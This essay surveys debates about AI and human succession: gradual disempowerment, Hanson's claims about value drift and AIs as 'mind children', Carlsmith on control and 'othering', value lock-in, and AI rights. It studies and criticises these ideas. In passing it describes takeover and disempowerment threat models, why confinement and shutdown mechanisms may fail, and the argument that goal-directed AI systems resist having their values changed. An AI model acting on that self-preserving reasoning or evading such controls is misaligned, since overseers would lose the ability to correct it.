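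Kulveit and colleagues separate two degrees of loss, much as Bostrom did in 2004. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or land because machines outbid them. Wiblin, who interviewed co-author David Duvenaud, reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. The paper gives no such number, and its argument does not imply one.

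### Replies to gradual disempowerment

The researcher Tom Davidson made the most direct reply, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that people will stop earning wages but argues that humanity will still have an income, because by default humans will own the machines. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners. If they do receive wages, competition among copies may push the wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone. He also thinks that a slow problem gives people time to notice and respond, with help from very capable AI.

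Kulveit answered arguments of this form in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. When he explains how people might lose their economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state might stop doing so, they reply that democratic culture will hold it to account, and when he turns to culture, they appeal to the economy or the government. Each reply assumes that some other part of society still works.

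This is a good answer to people who rely on redistribution, but it has less force against Davidson, who relies on ownership. Kulveit and his co-authors have other reasons to doubt that ownership is enough. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost its power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit also mentions the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that he can't spend as he likes. Critics have pointed out that kings did not simply let power slip away. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

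Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. He says people are selfish and incompetent, and that if the machines really are on our side, it may be a grave mistake to keep deciding everything ourselves. He compares this to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, which reverses Hanson's comparison by making humans the children. But good parents overrule a child partly to prepare the child to take over, and nobody in Davidson's picture expects humans to take over later.

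In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection to the gradual scenarios. He argues that they contain only feedback that makes things worse, as if a whole society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, sometimes before the thing they fear has arrived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI surveillance and policing could defeat it, but they spend much less time on what it would look like. If Jedlička is right, human influence may not fade quietly, but his argument does not show who would win the fight.

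### Disaster or succession

Suppose it does fade quietly. Over fifty years, machines take over the economy, the law and the arts, but nobody breaks a contract and everyone alive remains comfortable.

Kulveit and colleagues would call this a disaster. They say that even if the quality of life never fell below today's, people would lose the power to direct resources to their own ends, which would be an enormous loss of human potential. Hendrycks would also call it a disaster, partly because he expects the comfort to be temporary, since machines that had spread by putting themselves first would have little reason to keep supporting us. For Bostrom, the answer depends more on what the successors are like. He would see a civilisation in which nobody is conscious as a catastrophe even if it took over peacefully, but he thinks one full of happy and curious minds might be worth a good deal.

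Hanson would call it succession, at least if the successors were ems. He thinks their world does well on the usual tests because it contains a vast number of creatures who find their lives worth living. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he compares his readers to parents considering disowning a child. He asks them to study how the child lives before they decide, though he doesn't say they must accept the child. Some of the values they think the child has betrayed, he argues, may be opinions they happened to pick up. He says foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised the ways of industrial people.

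Every human generation loses all its influence, and few people regard that as a catastrophe, so losing influence can't be the whole of the disaster. Kulveit and colleagues' argument helps to explain why earlier losses weren't catastrophic. When the old died, the young took over their jobs, paid taxes and served in armies, so governments and firms still needed human beings and had reasons to look after them. A generation of machines would remove those reasons for everyone, including people not yet born.

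Ems don't fit this explanation well, because an em economy still needs human minds, only faster ones without bodies. Anyone who counts ems as people could accept Hanson's verdict and still worry about a takeover by AI systems built from scratch. Hanson expected human-level software of that kind to appear after the em economy had doubled many times, which could take less than a year at one doubling every three weeks.

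## Would human descendants differ from us as much as AIs? The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2012 Hanson had argued that machines would bring the same kinds of conflict as human descendants do. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he went further and argued that our human descendants would in time become as strange to us as any machine, so that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In April 2023 he based this on three assumptions:

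1. Culture can give people very different values, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, even a world without AI will soon contain people whose values differ greatly from ours. Some of them will be more powerful than we are while we are still alive. Hanson thought this was surprisingly close to the foom that Yudkowsky feared, but he saw three differences. In a foom, our descendants come from metal and mathematics rather than from parents, which he doubted could matter much. Change also comes faster, at a pace he found implausible, and a single machine is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of outdated people. He put the chance of a foom at much less than one per cent.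 But he thought that even without one, nobody could count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

### Othering and descendants

Hanson developed the claim in two essays for the online magazine Quillette. In the first, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accused people of "othering" AI systems, or treating them as a group to suspect, exclude or dominate. He expected many organisations to supply many competing systems. Makers and customers would choose how the systems behaved and would suffer most of the harm if the systems misbehaved, so they would have good reason to test them. He thought the systems would think and act roughly as people do, because they would have to fill roles that people had shaped.

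Hanson expected law to provide the remaining protection. Most working adults could band together today, kill the retired and take their property. He thinks fear stops them more than kindness does, because they could be punished or, as in his 1994 example of short and tall people, become the next victims. The essay also proposes insurance to help people without savings, for whom his 2012 remedy did nothing. It would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets that AI needs, such as hardware and energy, but only if AI suddenly took most jobs. People who couldn't afford the premium would need a benefactor.

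In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published later that year, Hanson argued that we should welcome strange successors as well as tolerate them. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AI systems our culture, including our taste for laughter, art, law and liberty, and they will pass it on to the systems they help build. He therefore considers them literally our descendants. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, over those that support their own generation, and so calls fear of AI a huge evolutionary mistake.

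He compares the fear to wanting to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might one day outnumber us. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to oppose, and the settlers would be our own children. But someone with good reason to think the settlers would come back and kill everyone on Earth would be right to keep them at home, and her reason would not be a preference for Earth over space.

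A more basic difficulty with the evolutionary argument is that natural selection may explain why people love their children, but that doesn't mean they ought to love whatever carries their traits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection to Hanson in 2023, saying that only moral reasoning could settle which loyalties he should have. Hanson's later defence of the word "descendants" weakens the argument further. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), he accepted that a pebble set moving by a kicked pebble is technically a descendant too, though not a valuable one. He said the descendants most worth supporting inherit more of our features and are more likely to go on reproducing. Whether AI systems deserve our support then depends on how much of us they inherit and keep, which is what his critics dispute.

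### Whether values change all the way down

Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" contains the usual reason for fearing AIs more than human descendants. He argued that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could make the future worthless. For example, minds with all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He concluded that a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He accepted that values can improve, but argued that improvement needs a standard, which we would also have to pass on.

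If value is fragile and, as Hanson claims, human values can drift anywhere, our great-grandchildren may ruin the future as thoroughly as a machine would. To avoid this conclusion, Yudkowsky needs something that holds human values in place, and the obvious candidate is the brain. He had argued in 2008 that people share nearly all their complex mental machinery, because sexual reproduction would break up any elaborate set of genes that only some people had. Hanson answers that our descendants need not keep this brain. He said that even a world of emulations would become strange, with no obvious limit on how strange.

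In a conversation with Hanson, the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that core values such as happiness have barely changed, while instrumental values, meaning things people want for the sake of something else, change a great deal. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases this conversation along with Hanson's talks with Aaronson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Grace wouldn't mind if she stopped enjoying broccoli, but she would if she stopped caring whether she enjoyed her food. Hanson replied that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us. He added that people seldom know which of their goals are basic, and can't tell, for example, whether they want money so that others will like them or want to be liked so that they can make money.

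Hanson also argued that values can be described at different levels of abstraction. Someone might not mind if a favourite song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as people liked music, or even if music did, as long as people enjoyed something complex that took skill. He could find no principle for choosing where to stop. Much of his disagreement with Grace depends on this choice. Tastes in songs change within months, but almost any society could be said to value "something like music", a claim so broad that it would be hard to find evidence against it. Grace could defend her view against any counterexample by calling the lost value instrumental, but Hanson's examples of change also tend to involve the more specific values.

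Mowshowitz instead asked how much we would mind the result. In Lantz's account, Hanson lists values that have changed since ancient times, such as worship of the old gods, respect for elders and family lineage, deference to authority and attitudes to romance. Mowshowitz replied that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC, and thought the same of most past human civilisations. Many people would probably share his judgment, and few would say the same of a galaxy of paperclips.

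### How far values have moved

Polls show that some values can change greatly within a few generations. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans similar questions for decades.

| Americans who... | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| approve of marriage between Black and white people | 4 per cent (1958) | 94 per cent (2021) |
| would vote for a qualified woman as president | 33 per cent (1937) | 93 per cent (2020) |
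| think same-sex marriage should be legal | 27 per cent (1996) | 71 per cent (2023) |
| belong to a church, synagogue or mosque | 73 per cent (1937) | 47 per cent (2020) |

The first row shows a near-total reversal in opinion over 63 years. Hanson is clearly right that moral opinion changes. But in the first three rows, people extended things they already valued, marriage and public office, to others they had excluded. Grace could say that the core value stayed the same while people changed their minds about who should benefit. The fall in religious membership fits Hanson's account better, although belonging to a church is not quite the same as valuing religion.

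There is also evidence of stability. In 2001 the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked broad values. In most places both groups put benevolence, meaning care for the people close to them, at or near the top, and power at or near the bottom. That supports Grace on the higher rungs of the ladder. It is weaker evidence about ancient Rome, because the teachers and students all lived at about the same time and had been through similar schools.

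These figures also cast doubt on Hanson's third assumption. If values changed fifty times as fast, Americans would have gone from 4 to 94 per cent approval of interracial marriage in about fifteen months, and support for same-sex marriage would have risen from 27 to 71 per cent in under seven months. People sometimes change their minds about such things in middle age, but hardly that fast, and the young take decades to replace the old. A society could change that quickly only if its minds were replaced or rewritten very quickly, which emulations and AI systems might make possible. An economy of ordinary people probably couldn't grow fifty times as fast either, since raising new workers takes too long. So the fast version of Hanson's claim, in which we live to meet our alien descendants, seems to need machine minds. Without them, human values might still end up very far from ours, but probably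 only after many generations.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), restated Hanson's charge as an argument:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely (a) to murder people, overthrow governments and steal, and (b) to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
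2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards their own group.

Carlsmith finds two empirical claims behind the second step, which is the one that matters. The claims are that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect, and that future humans will be less like us. He also points out that some differences deserve fear. For example, it isn't prejudice to keep your children away from a man who enjoys murder.

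Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for the first claim. Companies may train AI systems to fit into a human economy, but it doesn't follow that the systems will have values like ours. A butler can behave perfectly for years without caring about the family. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law will keep protecting people once AIs hold most of the hard power. Chalmers raised that objection in 2012, and the essays of 2023 don't answer it.

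One reader replied that Carlsmith had missed a part of Hanson's case that has little to do with values. The reader argued that clever people could in principle defeat everyone else in a fight but don't see themselves as a group, and that AIs may not either. Future conflicts might then have people and AIs on both sides. Colonial history supports another reader's answer that unless many of those AIs were reliably on our side, the result for us could be much the same as if AIs had united against us.

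On the second claim, Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified ancient people would be by us if they had time to think about it. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might change his mind if someone could explain to him why nobody is a slave by nature. In that case, our rejection of slavery would be a view he would endorse on reflection, not a drift away from his values. Hanson denies that reasoning has done much to change values, and says people mostly go along with the world around them. That is probably true of most people, but it doesn't settle Carlsmith's question, because someone can pick up a belief from the neighbours and later find good reasons for it.

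Others have argued that continuity separates human successors from machine ones. Aaronson told Hanson that he had little in common with himself at the age of two, but that an unbroken chain of similar selves connected them. He worried much more about a sudden break in such a chain than about its length. Hanson replied that each new AI will also resemble the last. In 2026 the bioethicist James Hughes, in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, revisited Nicholas Agar's 2010 warning that radically enhanced humans might become a hostile overclass. Hughes, who has long supported human enhancement, calls this a weak objection to gradual and democratic enhancement but a strong one to building completely alien machine minds.

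Carlsmith concedes more than most of Hanson's critics. He says that if Hanson is right, and human values would drift even without AI until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even on full reflection, then anyone who wants the future to be valuable has a reason to exert more control over human values too. That control should still leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection, so he isn't proposing to freeze today's opinions. He admits that even this makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks attempts to control the values of AIs should cause some of the same discomfort. The drift could be bad even if it would be wrong to prevent it through such control.

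Hanson's usual reply is that we are glad the Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone is glad of whatever produced their own values, and even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't. Hanson can't easily answer yes, because his claim about drift implies that they would be horrified. If so, their example gives us little reason to worry less.

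### Cultural drift

Hanson told Grace that his "most confident prediction" was that our descendants would be well adapted to their circumstances. By 2024 he was alarmed that modern people were not. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of a talk he gave that year, sets out the comparison with biology that he relies on. Evolution among species matters more than evolution within one. He thinks the same is true of cultures, so a world with few cultures has lost most of the more important kind of cultural evolution.

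In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, posted on 4 October 2026, Hanson gives three conditions for cultural evolution to work: variation between cultures, selection among them, and surroundings that don't change too fast. He says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Wars, famines and pandemics often destroyed them, and the economy grew very slowly. Now there are a hundred or so national cultures, which have merged into a few world cultures. These are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die, and the economy grows about fifty times as fast.

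The trouble only affects features that people have to share. A firm can try a new way of organising its staff, and if it fails, the firm goes bankrupt and others learn from it. Norms about marriage or morality can't vary in this way, because people punish neighbours who depart from them. Hanson therefore thinks we should change our methods freely but our basic goals cautiously. He thinks modern societies have done the opposite, by giving their highest status to activists who change values without any evidence that the new values help a society last.

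Falling birth rates are his clearest example. He expects the world's population to start shrinking in about thirty years and innovation to stop after that. Insular religious groups would then take over. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, double in number about every twenty years. There are now about 400,000, so at that rate they would reach eight billion in a little under three centuries. Hanson thinks democracy, gender equality and open intellectual inquiry would probably disappear unless somebody works them into a culture that can last.

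He softened this view slightly in a later post, *Cultural Scope*, where he noted that modern culture fixes fewer parts of life than peasant culture did, because firms and individuals now decide much for themselves. He wrote that drift in a narrower culture is "probably less severe" because fewer things can go wrong, and he suggested narrowing culture further.

Hanson's prediction of collapse is more doubtful than his account of drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by a blogger who had interviewed him, cites United Nations projections that population will peak around 2080, about 25 years later than Hanson predicts. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. The economist Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a founder of the study of cultural evolution, thinks scientific institutions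 have made progress much less dependent on population. Hanson says Boyd probably doesn't know the economics. Nobody has seen a rich technological world shrink for a century, so neither side has much evidence.

The premises about variety and selection are also open to question. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that differences in diversity going back to prehistory still show up in folklore, music and attitudes, despite pressure to converge. This doesn't show that the shared norms Hanson worries about still vary, but a single world culture looks some way off. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, blames a loss of variety on too much selection. He argues that competition drives people and organisations towards whatever they can measure, such as clicks or publication counts, and removes the variety that long-term adaptation depends on. His explanation need not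 conflict with Hanson's, since firms may compete fiercely while national cultures hardly compete, but the two imply very different remedies.

Hanson's remedy for cultural drift is more competition. In *The End Of Culture* (2026) he blames drift mainly on capitalism, which changed the parts of life it runs too fast for the rest to keep up. One solution would be to let capitalism run everything, including fertility and government, though he admits most people hate that idea. He also suggests learning to steer cultures deliberately and rewarding leaders when markets predict that their groups will last. The blogger who interviewed him found that modern values seemed to block every way out, and suspected that the reasoning was circular, because we are supposed to save the parts of our culture we treasure from natural selection, yet treasuring them over survival is supposedly what is killing us.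 The circle arises because a culture can be good at spreading without being good in any other way, so a culture may have to give up some of what we value in order to spread, or spread less in order to keep it.

### What parity would change

In the same 2026 post Hanson notes that companies already run the AI world on capitalist lines, so drift "might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy". He is no longer quite claiming parity, since he now thinks machine culture will probably adapt better than ours. But a culture is adaptive if it lasts and spreads, whatever it values, so Bostrom's immensely productive economy with nobody conscious in it would count as adaptive.

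Parity makes the human future more worrying without making an AI takeover any less bad. Suppose a woman values the future at 100 if nobody builds advanced AI and at 20 if AI takes over, a difference of 80. Hanson then persuades her that human values will drift almost as far without AI, and she lowers the first number to 25. The difference is now only 5, so she has less reason to stop anyone building AI. But she still values the AI future at 20, and she would now gain a great deal if somebody found a way to stop either kind of drift.

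She might instead decide that drift isn't so bad, and raise the AI future towards 100. Hanson leans this way when he compares AIs to grandchildren who are free to ignore our instructions. But the comparison supports this only if AIs change in the ways that past generations of humans did. Lantz suggested that the worriers don't much mind where the future drifts, but fear it getting stuck somewhere worthless, like a canoe hitting a rock. Hanson told Mowshowitz that he too would be disappointed by vast uniformity, though he didn't expect it.

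Besides the worth of the distant future, the first step in Carlsmith's reconstruction concerns the fear that AIs will kill or rob people, and here parity between AIs and human descendants has much less support. In 2023 Hanson pointed out that anyone who thinks AIs are far less aligned must also believe that human descendants are far less likely to kill their elders, and asked how sure we are of that. We can be fairly sure of it for ordinary human descendants, who are born helpless, grow up among the people they will replace, and take about twenty years to become adults. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026) Hanson allows that AI might bring the future forward, as though this were a minor qualification. But the speed matters to people alive today, because they would have to live with descendants who became alien in ten years rather than a thousand.

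## May one generation fix the values of the next? From "value totalitarianism" in 2012 to the present

Someone who expects to live among alien descendants might try to settle their values before they arrive. Hanson criticised that idea in 2012, in a comment on work by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers at the Singularity Institute. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon shared Chalmers's fear that a superintelligent machine might destroy us without malice, and they did not think people could negotiate with it. They concluded that its makers would have to give it stable and desirable goals before it became too strong to correct.

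Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it, so that safety research outpaces capability research. They doubted that lesser measures would be enough. Confining a machine, or rigging it to shut down if it misbehaved, would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would probably be about as hard to build safely as the thing it was meant to delay. Even if one team confined its machine, other teams might soon build their own less carefully. A friendly AI with a large enough lead, however, "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs".

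Hanson's comment appeared in the same book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces it. His answer to Chalmers had described two trends, growing capacity and accelerating growth. In the comment he added a third, that humanity's values have changed faster whenever its capacity changed faster. He concluded that conflict between generations would intensify whether or not anybody built AI. To illustrate this, he quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon but replaced "AI" with "descendant" and "humans" with "we".

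After the words are replaced, one sentence reads that a descendant may destroy us unless somebody has specifically programmed it to preserve what we value. This is implausible, since very few children kill their parents even though nobody programs them.

### The charge of value totalitarianism

Hanson defined political totalitarians as central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change through thorough and detailed control of social institutions. Value totalitarians would exert the same control over everything that affects values. Political totalitarians will give up economic growth to keep control, and he thought Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to give up growth in capacity until they could be sure of the values that came with it.

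Hanson thought the plan could work only under demanding conditions. It needs AI, since nobody can control children so closely. The AI must be transparent, so that its makers can see and set its goals, and this kind of AI must arrive early and be efficient. Then either every team must agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed must use them and stop all the others. Hanson doubted that anyone could do this, and he feared the concentration of power that even an attempt would need. He compared the plan to brainwashing children until they are so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. He still conceded that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

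The charge is partly fair, because a machine that permanently stops everyone else from building unsafe machines is a central power, whatever its makers intend. But Muehlhauser and Salamon did not propose to control what people value, and safety research can outpace capability research while both advance. Their condition about transparent design has since become harder to meet. The most capable systems now learn from enormous amounts of data, and their makers cannot inspect them and find a list of goals.

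In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave one reason to doubt Hanson's view that such conflicts are nothing new. They argued that a transfer of power to machines, unlike earlier conflicts between generations, might cause the extinction of the whole species and not only of particular peoples. Their point is correct, though limited. Hanson had listed extermination among the things the young might do to the old, but young people who exterminated their elders would leave human beings alive.

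### Whether the word "descendant" settles anything

The reader who reposted Hanson's comment added a reply on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, while saying that their own would look very different. The reader argued that calling a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child" would not lead anyone to treat it as one, so anyone who wants us to treat advanced AI systems as descendants has to show that they resemble descendants in the respects that matter. The reader added that makers may be able to choose how close the resemblance is, for example by building systems that feel or don't, and that a closer resemblance would need to be justified.

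The reply also argues that the accusation of brainwashing applies equally to careless makers. Suppose one method would produce a machine that is friendly to people and an easier method would produce an unfriendly one. If choosing the first method is brainwashing, so is choosing the second. Both teams' choices determine what their machine is like, and taking the easier path or choosing blindly doesn't excuse either team.

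This is a strong answer about starting values, but Hanson's example of brainwashing was about whether children can still question what they have learned. Two machines might start with the same values but differ greatly in how easily they could revise them. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a *stable* set of goals, which suggests a machine that would not revise them.

They argued that this matters less than it seems. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, because if the goal changes, the system will do less to achieve the original one. So a machine built carelessly would also resist having its values changed. If they are right, a mind that remains willing to reconsider its values is unusual, and somebody has to build it that way on purpose.

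Another reader of the repost thought Hanson had underestimated how much minds can vary. People disagree about which god to worship or which enemies they may kill, whereas a machine might want to convert the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The same reader added that human generations seldom have both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders, and that value totalitarianism would presumably be far more popular if they did. Most people accept strict control over somebody they are sure would otherwise kill them, so the moral question depends largely on the factual one of how sure anyone can be that the next generation would do so.

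### Lewis's master generation

The worry that one generation might control the next is much older than the debate about AI. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, gave it its best-known form in *The Abolition of Man*, lectures he published in 1943. He argued that what people call humanity's growing power over nature is usually the power of some people over others. Each generation shapes the world its successors inherit, he said, and in that sense has power over them. He asked readers to imagine an age that had thrown off the influence of its ancestors and could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Everyone born later would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because that age would have decided how they were to use them. Even within that generation, a small minority would make the decisions.

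Lewis did not object to teaching children values. In the old kind of education, he thought, teachers passed on a morality that bound them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. He called the new kind "merely propaganda" and compared it to a poultry-keeper raising young birds for purposes of which they know nothing. The people he named the Conditioners would stand outside morality and choose which parts of it to produce in others. Since they would have given up any standard for choosing, they would follow their own impulses.

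Makers of AI match parts of this picture uncomfortably well. They are few, they act before their creations can answer, and they may want traits in a machine that they would not want in themselves, such as a readiness to obey. But they can pass Lewis's test. Someone who trains a machine to be honest and holds herself to the same rule is closer to the old bird than to the poultry-keeper. The test gives little guidance on what to do when the machine would be dangerous without the training.

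Lewis's argument also assumed that only people who believe in an objective morality can avoid becoming Conditioners. Carlsmith's "On the abolition of man", from the same 2024 series as his discussion of Hanson, answers that people who think values come from human nature and not from the universe can still care about not being tyrants. That seems right, since plenty of people who don't share Lewis's beliefs object to brainwashing.

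### An open future and an author's life

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described a child's "right to an open future". A baby can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate its right to do so in advance by making sure it will have few choices when it grows up. He discussed the Amish, whose rapid growth Hanson would later cite. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Feinberg thought an education that fits a child for only one way of life closes off all the others. The same schooling probably helps explain why most Amish children stay, and therefore why the Amish are growing. So a community may have to choose between leaving its children free to go and making sure it lasts.

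The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep everything open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day misses the chance to do many other things, and one who tries everything misses the chance to play the violin very well. Parents can still avoid choosing a life that the child will have no means of leaving.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas extended the worry from upbringing to parents who might one day select their children's genes. He argued that children can reject a parent's expectation, or examine its origin and decide to keep it, but cannot argue with or undo a genetic choice. A designed person might therefore not feel like the sole author of her own life. She could also never reverse her relation to her designers, which Habermas thought would damage equality between the generations. He made an exception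 for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely presume that the child would consent.

Habermas thought it matters whether a parent or chance determines a child's genes, even though the child doesn't choose them either way, because only a parent has a plan for the child. His argument depends on there being an alternative that nobody chose. Parents who decline to select genes still get a child with a nature of its own, but developers who decline to give a machine any values get a machine with accidental values, or one that doesn't work. The arguments about children therefore give developers little reason to avoid choosing a machine's values. They do give developers reasons to leave the machine the means to examine and change those values, if it is the kind of mind that has a life to lead.

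Under presumed consent, a parent asks what the child, once grown, would have agreed to. This test has a problem when applied to machines, because their makers also decide what they will be inclined to agree to. A machine's later approval is therefore poor evidence that its makers chose well.

### Why earlier attempts wore off

Few generations have had to face Lewis's question seriously, because their attempts to fix their successors' values wore off. According to the traditional account, China's Qin dynasty burned the books of rival schools of thought in 213 BC. The dynasty fell within seven years, and the Han dynasty that followed later adopted Confucianism, one of the persecuted schools, as its official doctrine. A ruler who wants to fix values has to work through officials who have their own views, and who eventually die and are replaced by people who learn the doctrine imperfectly.

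Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. An institution could store a very detailed record of its goals and use error correction to keep it from changing. It could run AI systems that interpret the goals the same way every time, and check new systems against old ones before giving them any power. They thought an institution that did this, and became too strong for rivals to overthrow, could keep its goals for millions of years or longer.

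This reverses the usual complaint about indoctrination. Hanson wrote in his 2012 article that indoctrination can fade quickly, which is bad for elders but has saved later generations from their elders' mistakes. Perfect copying would preserve bad choices as well as good ones. It would also preserve a choice that was never meant to be permanent, if the first systems defended whatever values they happened to have.

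### Setting values, limiting actions and sharing power

Carlsmith's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays, is the most sustained attempt to say how much control is decent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The series is about how agents with different values should relate to one another and "the ethics of seeking and sharing power". A reader's summary, *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, lists attitudes we might take to future beings. We might trust that the universe, God or the AIs themselves will prove good, accept that all future beings will be alien and stop worrying, rely on moral ideas such as niceness, or adopt an outlook centred on growth and harmony.

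Carlsmith rejects blind trust, but he also thinks wanting to control everything is dangerous, and he worries that people who fear AI can slip into it. In "Being nicer than Clippy", named after an imaginary paperclip-making AI, he argues that much of what is wrong with such a machine is that it kills people and takes what they have. Its love of paperclips would matter much less if it respected other people's lives and property. People already live with others whose aims they don't share by respecting boundaries, cooperating, and giving some weight to what others want for themselves. He wants us to treat AI systems the same way, rather than behave like the paperclip maker in pursuit of better goals.

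"Control" can mean several things here, and they don't raise the same objections. The table compares them with what parents do.

| What the stronger side does | With a child | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets values | teaches the child to care about honesty | trains the system to prefer honest answers |
| Limits actions | sets a curfew | requires a person's approval before the system moves money |
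| Shares power | accepts the adult child's vote and choice of work | lets the system refuse tasks or own property |

Carlsmith uses an example to distinguish setting values from brainwashing. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duty. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that present-day AI training "does not look like creating a mind from scratch", and that it raises the worry about brainwashing much more seriously. A company that trains a system further is altering something that already exists. If that system already had values it cared about, the training would be more like turning Sally into Bill than like creating Bill instead of Sally.

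Parents shape the values of a child who already exists, and few people call that brainwashing, partly because an infant has no considered values to override. The worry should therefore be greater the more a system has developed its own values before its makers change them, whatever the system is made of.

Limits have an advantage over setting values, because they leave the mind free to think what it likes and outsiders can check whether they hold. Parents rely on limits while a child is weak and relax them as the child grows. By the time the child is strong enough to ignore a curfew, the parents are relying on the law and on what the child has come to care about. People could likewise give each machine more freedom as its record improved. But a machine could outgrow its limits in months, leaving people much less time to learn its character than parents have during a child's adolescence. Muehlhauser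 and Salamon's objection to confinement applies here too, because limits are weakest against the machines that most need them. That is why people who expect fast progress are so concerned with getting the values right first.

Sharing power is the riskiest of these options if the machines' values are bad and the most generous if they are good. It can begin before everyone is certain about those values. Societies give young adults power without examining each one's values, because any one of them can do only limited damage and the rest will resist. With machines, this works only if no machine or group of machines can overwhelm everybody else. One reader of Carlsmith's series agreed with most of what it argues directly but doubted that niceness and boundaries could solve the problem of superintelligence, writing that this "would be nice" but "no such viable plan exists". That objection is reasonable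 for machines that already outclass everyone, but weaker for the years before that, when people still decide what systems to build and how to treat them.

### What makers would owe

So far the main danger of control has been to people. If machines can have interests of their own, their makers might also wrong the machines. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue for this possibility as follows:

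1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. There could be AI systems that do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. So there could be AI systems that deserve similar consideration to human beings.

They mean possible machines with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering, and do not claim that any existed in 2015. They argue that only psychological and social facts matter directly, so a silicon body is irrelevant unless it affects how a being thinks, feels or relates to others. They also imagine replacing a person's brain a small part at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same work. If no single replacement removes her rights, she still has them after the last natural part is replaced.

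Critics are most likely to attack the second premise, by arguing that no machine can be conscious or that a being its owners can copy and restore loses less by dying. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that even the best-known sceptics leave open the possibility of a conscious artificial mind built in another way, and that makers could presumably build one as unique and fragile as a person. This is enough to support a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular system, which Schwitzgebel and Garza admit may be very hard.

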